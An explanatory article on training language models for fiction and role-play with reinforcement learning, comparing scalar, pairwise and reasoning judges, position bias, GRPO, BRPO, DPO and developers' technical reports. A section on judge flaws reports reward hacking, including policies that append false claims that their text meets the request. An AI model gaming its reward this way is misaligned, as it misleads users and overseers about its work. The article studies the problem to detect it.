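# Pairwise reward models and general-purpose language-model judges in reinforcement learning for creative writing and role-play

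## How a model is trained when no program can check its answers

Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each output and adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models have learned from ordinary text. For mathematics and programming, a short program can usually compute the reward by comparing the answer with the known solution or running the code. No such program exists for fiction, role-play and open conversation, so a second model has to supply the reward. Some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge, and it reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Others train a dedicated model that reads two responses to the same request and returns a verdict of one or a few tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes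 as units).

### One prompt, two stories

A model might be given the prompt "Write a story of under 400 words about a piano tuner who finds something inside a customer's piano." In story A, the tuner finds a child's tooth taped beneath a key, puts it back, and charges for the full hour. In story B, she finds a bundle of love letters and reads them aloud to the widower who owns the piano, and the story ends with a paragraph on how music outlives us. Both stories pass when a program counts the words and searches for "piano", but the program cannot establish which story is better, and two careful readers might also disagree.

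A mathematics problem is different because someone knows the answer in advance. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba paper on training models to write, defines the reward for such a problem as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. This rule can't score responses to the piano prompt, which has no correct answer. The paper arranges tasks along a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end, question-answering across school and university subjects in the middle, and creative writing and multi-turn dialogue at the other end. Researchers call this last group non-verifiable tasks.

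### Learning from a group of responses

Several algorithms can use rewards to update the policy, which is the language model being trained. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning.

The policy first writes several responses to one prompt. They differ because a language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution. These responses form a rollout group. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 responses per question; Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used 8. The judge then gives each response a reward, and the algorithm computes the response's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group average:

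Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lower it for every token in responses with a negative one. It caps the size of each step so that one batch doesn't change the policy too much, and the standard version adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

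If the policy writes four piano stories and the judge scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first story more likely and the last two less likely, while the second has no effect. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

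This formula uses only relative rewards. If the judge adds three points to every story, the advantages stay the same, but ranking the wrong story first does harm. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise when the scores are close together. With scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last story receives an advantage of 1.73, more than the story above that beat its group average by two points. That tenth of a point may be only noise in the judge's scoring, but the division turns it into a full-strength training signal. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the division as a trade-off. Some researchers propose dropping it, but doing so gives less weight to questions on which the model rarely succeeds, and those rare successes may be worth learning from. If all the scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so versions such as the one in the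 paper *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A group with equal scores then affects the policy only through the penalty for drift.

### Preference data and the scalar reward model

GRPO needs a score for each response, but scores for single responses are expensive to collect at scale, as Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM*, a paper on reward models. Comparisons cost less, so preference data usually consist of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that won. Paid annotators can supply the labels, and so can the public without knowing it. For example, *LitBench* (2025), a dataset and benchmark for creative writing, pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as the winner. A model can also label pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and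 Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on the Reddit votes and used its verdicts to train smaller judges.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links comparisons to scores. It assigns each response a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

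Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. To train a model on this formula, the developer minimises −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the preference data. The penalty for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winning story one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the losing story one point higher. Training reduces the penalty by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's.

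This training usually produces a scalar reward model. The developer adds a layer to a language model that converts its internal state after the last token into one number, then trains the combined model with the Bradley-Terry penalty. Although it is trained on pairs, the finished model scores one story at a time.

A Bradley-Terry reward model's scores have no absolute meaning, because the formula uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt. Nothing in the data ties a horror story's score to that of a love poem written for another prompt. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO suits such a model because it also compares responses only within a prompt. The assumption that each response has one hidden score is more restrictive. Readers might prefer story A to B for its restraint, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its plot, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. *Generative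 Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) proposed dropping this assumption and having a language model predict the winner of each pair directly.

### Judges that answer in text

A language model can compare two stories without such training. The developer writes a prompt containing the original request, one or two responses and instructions on what to value, then takes the verdict from the model's reply. A model used this way is called a general-purpose judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) examined this practice and named scalability and explainability as its two main benefits.

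A generative reward model starts from the same place and then learns from preference data. Mahan and colleagues built two kinds. One reads the prompt and both responses and outputs only the token that names the winner; training raises the probability of the correct token. The other reasons step by step in text, called a chain of thought, before naming the winner. Even a single token can express how strongly the model prefers a response, through the probability the model assigns to it. The reward model behind *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model, compares two responses and uses the probability of "YES" or "NO" as the reward.

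Preference data seldom include any reasoning for the second kind of model to imitate. But the label shows which story should win, so a program can check a judge's verdict even though it can't check how good a story is. Developers can therefore train the judge by reinforcement learning with a simple rule. Jia and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 1,000 critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then applied GRPO with a reward based on whether the model scored the preferred text higher (1) or lower (−1) than the other. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, and then used a similar second stage.

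### Three separate choices

A developer who needs a judge makes three independent decisions. The first is whether the judge scores one response alone (pointwise) or compares two responses to the same prompt (pairwise). *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for long and short creative texts, uses pairwise comparison partly because creative writing has no definitive right answer to score against. An algorithm such as GRPO then needs a way to turn the comparisons into one reward per response. The second decision is whether to use a reasoning judge, which writes a chain of thought before its verdict, or a model that gives only a short verdict. The third is whether to train the judge on preferences or only prompt it.

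| Judge | Responses read at once | Written reasoning | Trained on preferences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One | No | Yes | Bradley-Terry model in *LitBench* |
| Short-verdict pairwise reward model | Two | No | Yes | Reward model in *Seed1.5-Thinking* |
| Reasoning pairwise reward model | Two | Yes | Yes | Writing judge of Jia and colleagues |
| Reasoning pointwise reward model | One | Yes | Yes | The judge of Song and colleagues |
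| General-purpose reasoning judge, pairwise | Two | Yes | No | Prompted Llama model in Mahan and colleagues |
| General-purpose reasoning judge, pointwise | One | Yes | No | Untrained Qwen3 models in Song and colleagues |

In an experiment by Mahan and colleagues, having a judge reason in writing before its verdict raised accuracy by about fifteen points before the judge was trained on preferences and by almost nothing afterwards, at least on pairs that resembled the training data. All the judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and judged pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests rather than fiction. They were scored on static accuracy, the share of a fixed set of labelled pairs on which the judge picks the labelled winner. The untrained model scored 52.25% when prompted to answer at once, little better than chance, and 67.75% when prompted to reason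 first. After training, the version that gave only a short verdict scored about 73 to 74%, and the best reasoning version scored 73.9%.

A developer who replaces a general-purpose reasoning judge with a short-verdict pairwise reward model removes the judge's chain of thought and introduces training on preference data. If the old judge scored stories one at a time, the developer also switches to comparing pairs. If the policy then writes better stories, the developer cannot tell which of these changes caused the improvement.

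Most experiments vary less than that. Liu and colleagues used only trained judges to train policies, and mainly compared reasoning with short verdicts. Most of their judges were pointwise, with a smaller pairwise extension. Raychev and colleagues used only pairwise judges. They mainly compared trained short-verdict models with trained reasoning models, and ran a smaller test of trained judges against judges that were only prompted, at one model size. Their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the short-verdict models learned by imitating correct labels and the reasoning models learned by GRPO. The paper accordingly presents it as a comparison of two training recipes. Jia and colleagues compared a pairwise reasoning model with a scalar reward model, which differs from it in two of the three respects, and used a different reinforcement learning algorithm with each.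 Evidence about any one of these differences is only indirect evidence about the full replacement.

### Flaws in the judge, and how researchers detect them

A judge model only approximates readers' preferences, so a policy can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's flaws without writing better stories. This is called reward hacking. In creative writing, Jia and colleagues describe trained models that append long explanations of how perfectly their text meets the request, even when it does not. For example, a policy might answer the piano prompt with 700 words and a closing note that claims the story is brief. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, rates the risk as substantially higher in non-verifiable tasks, where every reward is a proxy.

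Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of quality. A judge that favours the first response, for example, picks story A when A comes first and story B when B comes first. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. A common precaution is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Raychev and colleagues did this during policy training and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

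Testing a judge on a fixed set of story pairs can reveal a poor one before training starts. The large judge that Raychev and colleagues trained on Reddit votes picked the more popular story in 79% of 1,000 pairs it had not seen. But people wrote those stories, whereas during reinforcement learning a judge evaluates the policy's stories, which change as training proceeds. A judge that is accurate on Reddit fiction may be wrong about the policy's many variations on a sentence that once earned a high reward.

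Researchers monitor training with a reference evaluator, which some papers call the gold judge. This separate judge measures the policy but supplies no reward. If the training judge scores the new piano stories ever higher while the reference evaluator scores them lower, the policy is probably hacking its reward. This check is only as reliable as the evaluator. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b and Raychev and colleagues used their Reddit-trained judge, so in both cases a "better" policy is one whose stories a particular language model rates higher. The Reddit-trained judge's ratings are ultimately based on votes on the website, not on the choices of readers asked to compare two stories.

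## How a comparison of two responses becomes a reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each story in a rollout group, but a pairwise judge compares two stories at a time. Developers turn these comparisons into rewards in several ways, which differ mainly in what each story is compared with. That choice affects how much the policy can learn from a group and whether the reward curve shows any progress.

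### One call to the judge

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, treat the comparison as a question for a language model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The prompt for their short-verdict model contains the request, both responses, and a yes-or-no question about whether one response is better than the other. The tokens "yes" and "no" each have a raw score, called a logit, and if the other tokens have almost no probability, then

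P(yes) ≈ sigmoid(logit(yes) − logit(no))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses the difference between two logits instead of the difference between two story scores. The model computes the logits from both stories together, so it does not need to score story A on its own.

The developer can give the winner 1 and the loser 0, or reward each response with the judge's probability that it is the better one. Suppose the judge's probability for the winner is 0.55 in one pair and 0.95 in another. With binary rewards, both winners receive 1, although the judge was almost undecided about the first pair. Xu and colleagues use the probability, which preserves the difference. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small general-purpose model, uses a binary reward.

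A reasoning judge randomly samples a chain of thought before giving its verdict, so two runs on the same pair can produce different verdicts. Some developers therefore run the judge several times and combine the votes. The judge of Jia and colleagues writes criteria suited to the pair, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each text. They use only the order of the two scores to train the policy.

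### Judging both orders

Suppose the judge gives story A a 0.8 probability of being better when it reads A first, but only 0.6 when it reads B first. Xu and colleagues average the two:

r(A over B) = ½ [P(A better | A first) + P(A better | B first)]

The reward is 0.7. Two identical stories always receive 0.5, however biased the judge is, because swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. On an internal Chinese test set, the judge's static accuracy was 68.3% in one order, 68.4% in the other, and 69.5% after averaging. On a set with unfamiliar prompts, averaging gave 74.4%, the same as the better order alone.

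Averaging corrects the reward but leaves the bias in the judge. Xu and colleagues therefore put both orders of every pair into the same training batch and added a swap-consistency penalty. Yang and colleagues adopted the penalty and describe it in terms of margins. Let m(A, B) be the judge's predicted lead of A over B when it reads A first, and m(B, A) its predicted lead of B over A when it reads B first. The penalty is the squared difference between the margin and the negated margin for the swapped pair, averaged over the training pairs:

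L_swap = (m(A, B) − [−m(B, A)])² = (m(A, B) + m(B, A))²

If a consistent judge puts A two points ahead when A comes first, it puts B two points behind when B comes first. The margins, 2 and −2, sum to zero, so there is no penalty. If the judge adds half a point to whichever story it reads first, the margins become 2.5 and −1.5 and the penalty is 1. A's real lead cancels out of the sum, leaving only the bias. The penalty therefore can't teach the judge which story is better, and a judge that calls every pair a tie incurs no penalty, so it only supplements the ordinary training on labels. Xu and colleagues use probabilities instead of margins, (P(A better | A first) − P(A better | B first))², which comes to 0.04 in the example above, and give the penalty a weight of only 0.1.

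Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Writing-RL*, a paper on long-form writing, judge each pair once and always show the policy's text second. They expect judges to favour the first text, so this order should put the policy at a disadvantage. It does so only if the judge has that bias. The judge of Jia and colleagues initially favoured the second text, even though it was trained on critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first. With such a judge, showing the policy's text second would give the policy an advantage.

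### Win rate against the whole group

The most thorough method compares every story with every other story in its rollout group. The reward is the story's win rate:

rᵢ = (number of other stories that story i beats) / (G − 1)

G is the number of stories in the group. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward to train small models on fiction and health advice, with a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge.

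Suppose the policy writes four piano stories and the judge consistently ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none, so their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, which gives the advantages in the third column of the table. The remaining columns show the results when each story is compared only with B, counting B against itself as a tie, and when the judge's preferences form a cycle.

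| Story | Win rate, consistent ranking | GRPO advantage | Score against B alone | GRPO advantage | Win rate, cycle among A, B and C | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.51 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.90 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −1.73 |

Win rates from hard verdicts record only the order of the stories. If D were gibberish and the other three were excellent, the advantages would still be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training would make the excellent story C less likely. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its hard verdicts would retain some information about how much the stories differ in quality.

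A judge's preferences can form a cycle. For example, it might prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefer all three to D. A, B and C each win two comparisons, so training treats them as equally good and raises the probability of all three. If the group contained only A, B and C, each would win once, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the comparisons.

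A policy can improve even when its stories compete only with each other. Motwani and colleagues assume that each story has a true quality between 0 and 1, and that a judge picks one of two random stories from the policy. If the stories have qualities of 0.4 and 0.6 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the expected quality of its choice is 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a random pick. They prove that a sufficiently small, idealised training step raises the policy's average quality in proportion to this gain. The gain is zero if all the stories are equally good or if the judge can't tell them apart. It is negative if the judge favours worse stories on average, weighted by the difference in quality, which can happen once the policy exploits the judge's errors. Motwani and colleagues offer the proof as an explanation of the mechanism, not as a guarantee for real GRPO runs.

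Motwani and colleagues also have the judge compare stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, and take a weighted average of the win rates. They add a criterion every 100 steps and give the newest criterion half of the total weight. When they kept this schedule but replaced the comparisons with absolute scores, the trained model's win rate against its starting version fell from 73.9% to 55.7% on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts for which GPT-5.2 judges the responses. The same change made little difference on health questions, where the improvement over the starting model fell from 14.6% to 13.4%. Their explanation is that a judge can reliably score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" without seeing a second answer, but that this is harder for the quality of a plot.

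### One opponent from the group

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, so some methods compare every story with a single reference. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the algorithm that Jia and colleagues introduced in *Writing-Zero*, draws this reference at random from the group itself:

Rᵢ = 1 if response i outscores the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise

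BRPO uses this number as the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. A tie or a split vote counts as a loss. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split vote should receive zero instead.

If BRPO draws story B as the reference, A receives 1 and both C and D receive −1. Training pushes equally hard against C, the third-best story, and D, the worst, because neither the judge nor the algorithm has compared them with each other. The table shows that GRPO with the same single reference has this problem too, since C's advantage falls from −0.45 to −0.90 while D's moves closer to zero. If BRPO draws D instead, A, B and C all receive 1, and training makes C more likely even though it is below the group's average.

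These errors average out over many draws. A story that beats more of its group is more likely to beat a random reference, so its expected reward rises linearly with its win rate. BRPO's reward is in effect a noisy estimate of the full win rate from one opponent per story. Cycles add to the noise. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, story A receives 1 when the reference is B and −1 when it is C.

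If the reference is unusually good or bad, almost every response in the group gets the same reward. BRPO therefore discards a prompt if the absolute value of the sum of the rewards exceeds 0.6 times the group size. In a group of 16, this happens when at most 3 or at least 13 responses beat the reference. If the judge ranked all 16 consistently, BRPO would discard the prompt for 7 of the 16 possible choices of reference. The filter also guards against references with a superficial feature that the judge is too sensitive to, since the policy could otherwise learn that feature.

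Jia and colleagues first considered using a strong response from an earlier group as the reference, but rejected this because the policy soon surpasses that response and learns little from beating a weaker one. A reference from the current group improves along with the policy.

### Reference answers from outside the group

A developer can also write or generate the reference before training. Lei and colleagues give the policy a reward of 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, with Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose model, as the judge. They tested several fixed references on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored by a language model. The starting model scored 83.71. Training against its own earlier responses raised the score to 86.80, and training against Qwen-Plus responses raised it to 86.98. Training against the best available answer to each prompt produced a score of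 82.51, lower than the starting model's.

The paper attributes this failure to a lack of rewards, because a policy that almost always loses early in training rarely learns what a winning response looks like. It also argues that weak references stop being useful once the policy beats them easily. The scores support this claim less well, since training against the weakest references came within 0.2 points of the best result.

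Writing-RL addresses both problems with a schedule of progressively harder references:

1. Before training, the starting policy and four stronger models each answer every prompt, and a separate judge scores the answers and sorts them from weakest to strongest.
2. The policy first competes with the weakest answer to each prompt, which is usually its own.
3. When the policy wins, the next stronger answer becomes the reference for that prompt. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same.

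Each prompt advances separately, so the policy might face its third opponent on the piano story and still face its first on a eulogy. A single win moves the policy up to the next opponent, and the algorithm never moves it back down, so one mistaken verdict can leave it with an opponent that is too strong. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, the starting model scored 82.17. Training without a schedule raised the score to 83.41, a simpler split of the data by difficulty raised it to 83.83, and the full schedule raised it to 84.49. Most of the gain therefore came from training against references, which doesn't require a schedule. The schedule's lead over the simpler split is close to the variation between runs, which was about half a point.

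### Pairwise PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) can also learn from comparisons. Its second network, called the value network, reads the unfinished response and predicts the final reward. PPO then credits tokens that improve the prospects and penalises tokens that worsen them. In the pairwise version by Xu and colleagues, the final reward is the probability that the response beats a reference answer, averaged over both orders. Training maximises

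expected P(response beats reference) − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the usual penalty for drift and β sets its weight.

The reward depends on a reference response that the policy isn't given while it writes. A value network that receives the reference can predict the result more accurately, but its estimates then rely on information the policy doesn't have. Without the reference, the network has to predict the result of a comparison from only one of the two responses. Xu and colleagues tried both designs. For the version without the reference, they trained a scalar reward model to imitate the pairwise judge and used its scores as targets for the value network. Giving the network the reference produced better results on five of six abilities; the language score, for example, was 59.5 instead of 57.2. They attribute the weaker results to errors in the imitation model,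 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reference. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no value network.

Using a probability as the reward also limits the reward for extending a lead. If the difference between the logits rises from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but a rise from 4 to 5 adds only about 0.01. Xu and colleagues argue that this reduces reward hacking, because exaggerating a feature further adds little reward on prompts where the policy already wins. The protection is weaker in GRPO, where dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify tiny differences again.

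In this method, the starting model writes n responses to each prompt, and a scalar reward model picks the best one as the reference. The trained policy's overall score rose from 39.2 with n = 1 to 41.7 with n = 30, then fell to 41.2 with n = 50, which the paper attributes to the scalar model's unreliability among very high scores. Using the worst of five responses as the reference gave 40.1, better than using a random one. The paper's explanation is that a random response is strong for some prompts and weak for others, so the same win probability means different things on different prompts. These tests covered reasoning, coding, language and other general abilities, so the best value of n for fiction may differ.

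In the main test of a 70-billion-parameter model, pairwise PPO scored 52.3 overall and standard PPO scored 50.9. The two methods differed in both the reward model and the training objective, and the test did not measure creative writing separately.

### Preference pairs without a reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from the verdicts without first turning them into rewards. The original method uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. In online DPO, the current policy writes the responses during training, the judge names the winner of each pair, and the algorithm updates the policy with that pair. The penalty has the Bradley-Terry form:

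−log sigmoid(β [g(winner) − g(loser)]), where g(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, so g measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The developer chooses the constant β. With β = 0.1, the penalty for a pair starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 once the winner's log-probability has risen by 5 and the loser's has fallen by 5. By then the pair's influence on the policy is about half as strong as at the start.

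The four ranked stories make six pairs. At the start of DPO training, each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down with equal force. A wins three times, for a net push of 3. B wins twice and loses once, for a net push of 1, while C ends at −1 and D at −3. The GRPO advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 are in the same proportions, so DPO and GRPO begin in the same direction, apart from GRPO's adjustment for response length. They diverge later, as DPO gives less weight to pairs it has already separated. A developer who trains only on the best and worst stories loses whatever the policy could have learned from B and C.

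Xu and colleagues object that DPO treats a whole response as a single action, which makes it hard to tell which tokens made the response win. GRPO with one reward per story has the same problem, because every token in a story receives the same advantage. Basic DPO also ignores how strongly the judge prefers the winner, so a preference of 0.55 counts as much as one of 0.95.

### Why the average win rate stays at one half

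When verdicts are consistent, each comparison is worth one point, which goes to the winner or is split in a tie. Four stories make six pairs, so they share six points. Each story's points are divided by its three comparisons, so the win rates add up to 2 and average 1/2. In a group of G stories, dividing the G(G − 1)/2 points by G − 1 comparisons per story gives win rates that add up to G/2 and again average 1/2. This holds even if the verdicts form a cycle. Motwani and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the expected reward, assuming only that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A add up to 1.

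Four clumsy stories from the first day of training and four excellent ones from the last therefore receive the same average reward. The reward curve stays flat whether the policy improves or collapses into gibberish. Training still works because the rewards differ within each group. BRPO's average also doesn't track progress, because over all possible references it stays just below zero.

If the curve settles away from one half, the judge is the cause. Suppose a developer calculates each story's win rate by always showing that story first, and the judge picks the first text 60% of the time. The average win rate is then 0.6, however good the stories are. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results brings it back to one half.

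A fixed external reference gives a more useful reward curve, because the average reward rises as the policy beats the reference more often. Under Writing-RL's schedule, the curve is less informative because each win brings a harder opponent, so the reward can fall while the writing improves. Motwani and colleagues tracked progress separately by comparing the policy's stories with those of its starting version. By step 1,300, the trained model won about 75% of these comparisons, although its average win rate within each group had to remain at one half. A rising reward can also be misleading. In their run with absolute scores, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate against the starting model showed no consistent improvement.

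## What developers say they use, and why

Companies that release language models often publish technical reports on how they trained them, and these reports are the main public record of which judges developers use for writing and role-play. Most describe the judge in only a paragraph or two, giving a reason for choosing it but few measurements.

### The case for a judge that answers in a few tokens

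The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the language-model laboratory of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, makes the most direct argument against general-purpose judges. It describes a small model that went through three stages of reinforcement learning. The first two covered science and programming, where software can check the answers, and the third covered tasks such as creative writing and role-play. Many developers have a general-purpose language model score the responses to such tasks. The Nanbeige team objects that the judge often writes a long chain of thought before its verdict, which takes a lot of time, and that training against it is prone to reward hacking. The team therefore trained a pairwise reward model that needs only a few tokens to express a preference and, according to the report, shows "strong resistance to reward hacking".

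Before training, a strong model such as Nanbeige3.5-Pro writes a reference response to each prompt. The reward model then compares each of the policy's responses with the reference and assigns a score based on its preference.

The objection about time is sound in principle, because a language model generates one token at a time and a long critique takes many more steps than a short verdict. The claim about reward hacking doesn't follow from the length of the verdict, because a judge that writes no reasoning also has flaws that a policy can learn to exploit. The team doesn't report how long each kind of judge takes or what happened when a general-purpose judge supplied the reward. It also removed GRPO's penalty for drift, which is one of the usual restraints on a policy that has begun to exploit its judge.

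The finished model did well for its size, scoring 79.03 on the WritingBench leaderboard of November 2025. That was about level with the far larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 (78.92) and behind GPT-5 (83.87). Literature and arts was the weakest of its six subject areas, at 76.05. But before reinforcement learning began, the team had already fine-tuned the model on more than 30 million examples and trained it to imitate a larger model. One fine-tuning technique, in which models repeatedly criticise and revise the example answers, raised the score on Arena-Hard V2 by 16% without using the reward model. The benchmark uses a language model to judge answers to difficult requests and creative-writing prompts.

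This report is the only one of the eight that gives both speed and reward hacking as reasons to replace a general-purpose judge. Three of the eight come from Boss Zhipin, two from Nvidia, and one each from ByteDance, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI. They are a small sample of what laboratories published in 2025 and 2026, so other reports may also give both reasons.

### Three designs from one laboratory

The Nanbeige team changed its reward design twice in the following seven months, and neither later report repeats the argument.

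For *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (February 2026), the team used two reward models in turn. It started with a pointwise model because the fine-tuned policy repeated itself and reasoned at unnecessary length. The reward model was trained on a large set of human preferences, and the team found that it gave low scores to repetitive and hard-to-read answers without a special rule for them. The share of programming answers that exceeded the length limit fell from 5.27% to 0.38%.

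The team then switched to a pairwise model because the pointwise stage could not bring further improvement with so little high-quality preference data. To get more comparisons, the team had a strong model and a weak model answer the same prompts, then used a checklist to filter the pairs of answers and label the winners. The table shows the policy's scores after each stage.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After the pointwise stage | After the pairwise stage |
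|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2 (difficult requests and creative writing) | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| Multi-Challenge (conversations with several turns) | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The pairwise stage brought the larger gain on both conversation benchmarks, while the programming score fell by 0.4 points, which may be noise. But this stage also trained the policy further, with a judge that had learned from new data. The team reports no run that continued with the pointwise model for the same number of steps, so some of the gain might have come from the extra training, regardless of the judge.

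The evidence about fiction is even weaker. The new pairs came from programming and general chat, and the team reports only a combined Arena-Hard V2 score for the pairwise stage, so the 7.2-point gain could have come mostly from the benchmark's difficult requests rather than its creative writing prompts.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (July 2026) describes only a pointwise reward model, which favours answers that are correct, relevant, well formatted and properly finished, and penalises repetition. The team trained the policy in two stages, first on responses with written reasoning and then mainly on responses without it. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, the share of malformed or overlong answers fell from 17% to 2%, and accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

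The team doesn't explain why it dropped the pairwise stage. It may have done so because the new model is mainly meant to use software tools, write code and do office work. An endless loop or a malformed command can ruin such a task, and a pointwise model can penalise these faults without seeing a second answer. None of the report's benchmarks tests fiction, so the change isn't evidence that pairwise rewards had failed on stories.

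### Stories and mathematics in the same training run

ByteDance adopted a similar judge in April 2025, eight months before the first of these Nanbeige reports, but for a different reason. The *Seed1.5-Thinking* team trained its policy on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and on non-verifiable tasks such as creative writing, role-play and translation. A verifier supplied the reward for mathematics by checking answers against a known solution. For the non-verifiable tasks, the team used a pairwise reward model trained on human preferences, mainly on tasks such as creative writing and summarisation.

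The team reports that this model made training more stable, particularly when the two kinds of task were mixed. The team suggests that conventional reward models sometimes produce outlier scores out of scale with the verifier's rewards. For example, a correct proof might earn 1 and a wrong one 0, while a scalar reward model scores most stories between −2 and 2 but gives one a 9. Unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, that story can affect the policy far more than any proof. The pairwise model's reward is a probability, so it can't exceed 1.

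This explanation concerns the reward's range, which doesn't depend on whether the judge reads one response or two. A sigmoid function could also keep a scalar model's scores between 0 and 1. The ByteDance team doesn't report trying this and gives no figures for the improvement in stability. Its other argument, which does depend on comparison, is that a judge that sees two responses can focus on their differences and pay less attention to irrelevant details.

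The team also removed prompts whose sampled responses all received similar scores, since the policy could learn little from them. It then removed prompts on which an earlier model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, had already raised its reward beyond a set threshold. In the team's experiments, training too hard on these prompts made the policy stop exploring new kinds of response too early, and its performance fell. The choice of prompts, as well as the judge, may therefore have helped keep the final run stable.

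In human evaluations on everyday tasks, Seed1.5-Thinking received 8.0% more positive feedback than DeepSeek R1. The models differ in almost every part of their training, so the result is weak evidence about the reward model.

### Judges that reason before they score

Nvidia also trains a pairwise reward model, but has it write out its reasoning before scoring. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the policy. The judge reads the conversation and two responses, then describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response. It then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

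Nvidia trained the judge with GRPO on labelled pairs, using the reward

R = −10F − |h₁ − h₁\*| − |h₂ − h₂\*| − |r − r\*|

Here h₁ and h₂ are the judge's helpfulness scores, r is its ranking, and the starred values are the labels. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the labelled scores are 4 and 2 and the labelled ranking is 2, a judge that gives scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1 receives −2. The judge therefore learns which response is better and by how much.

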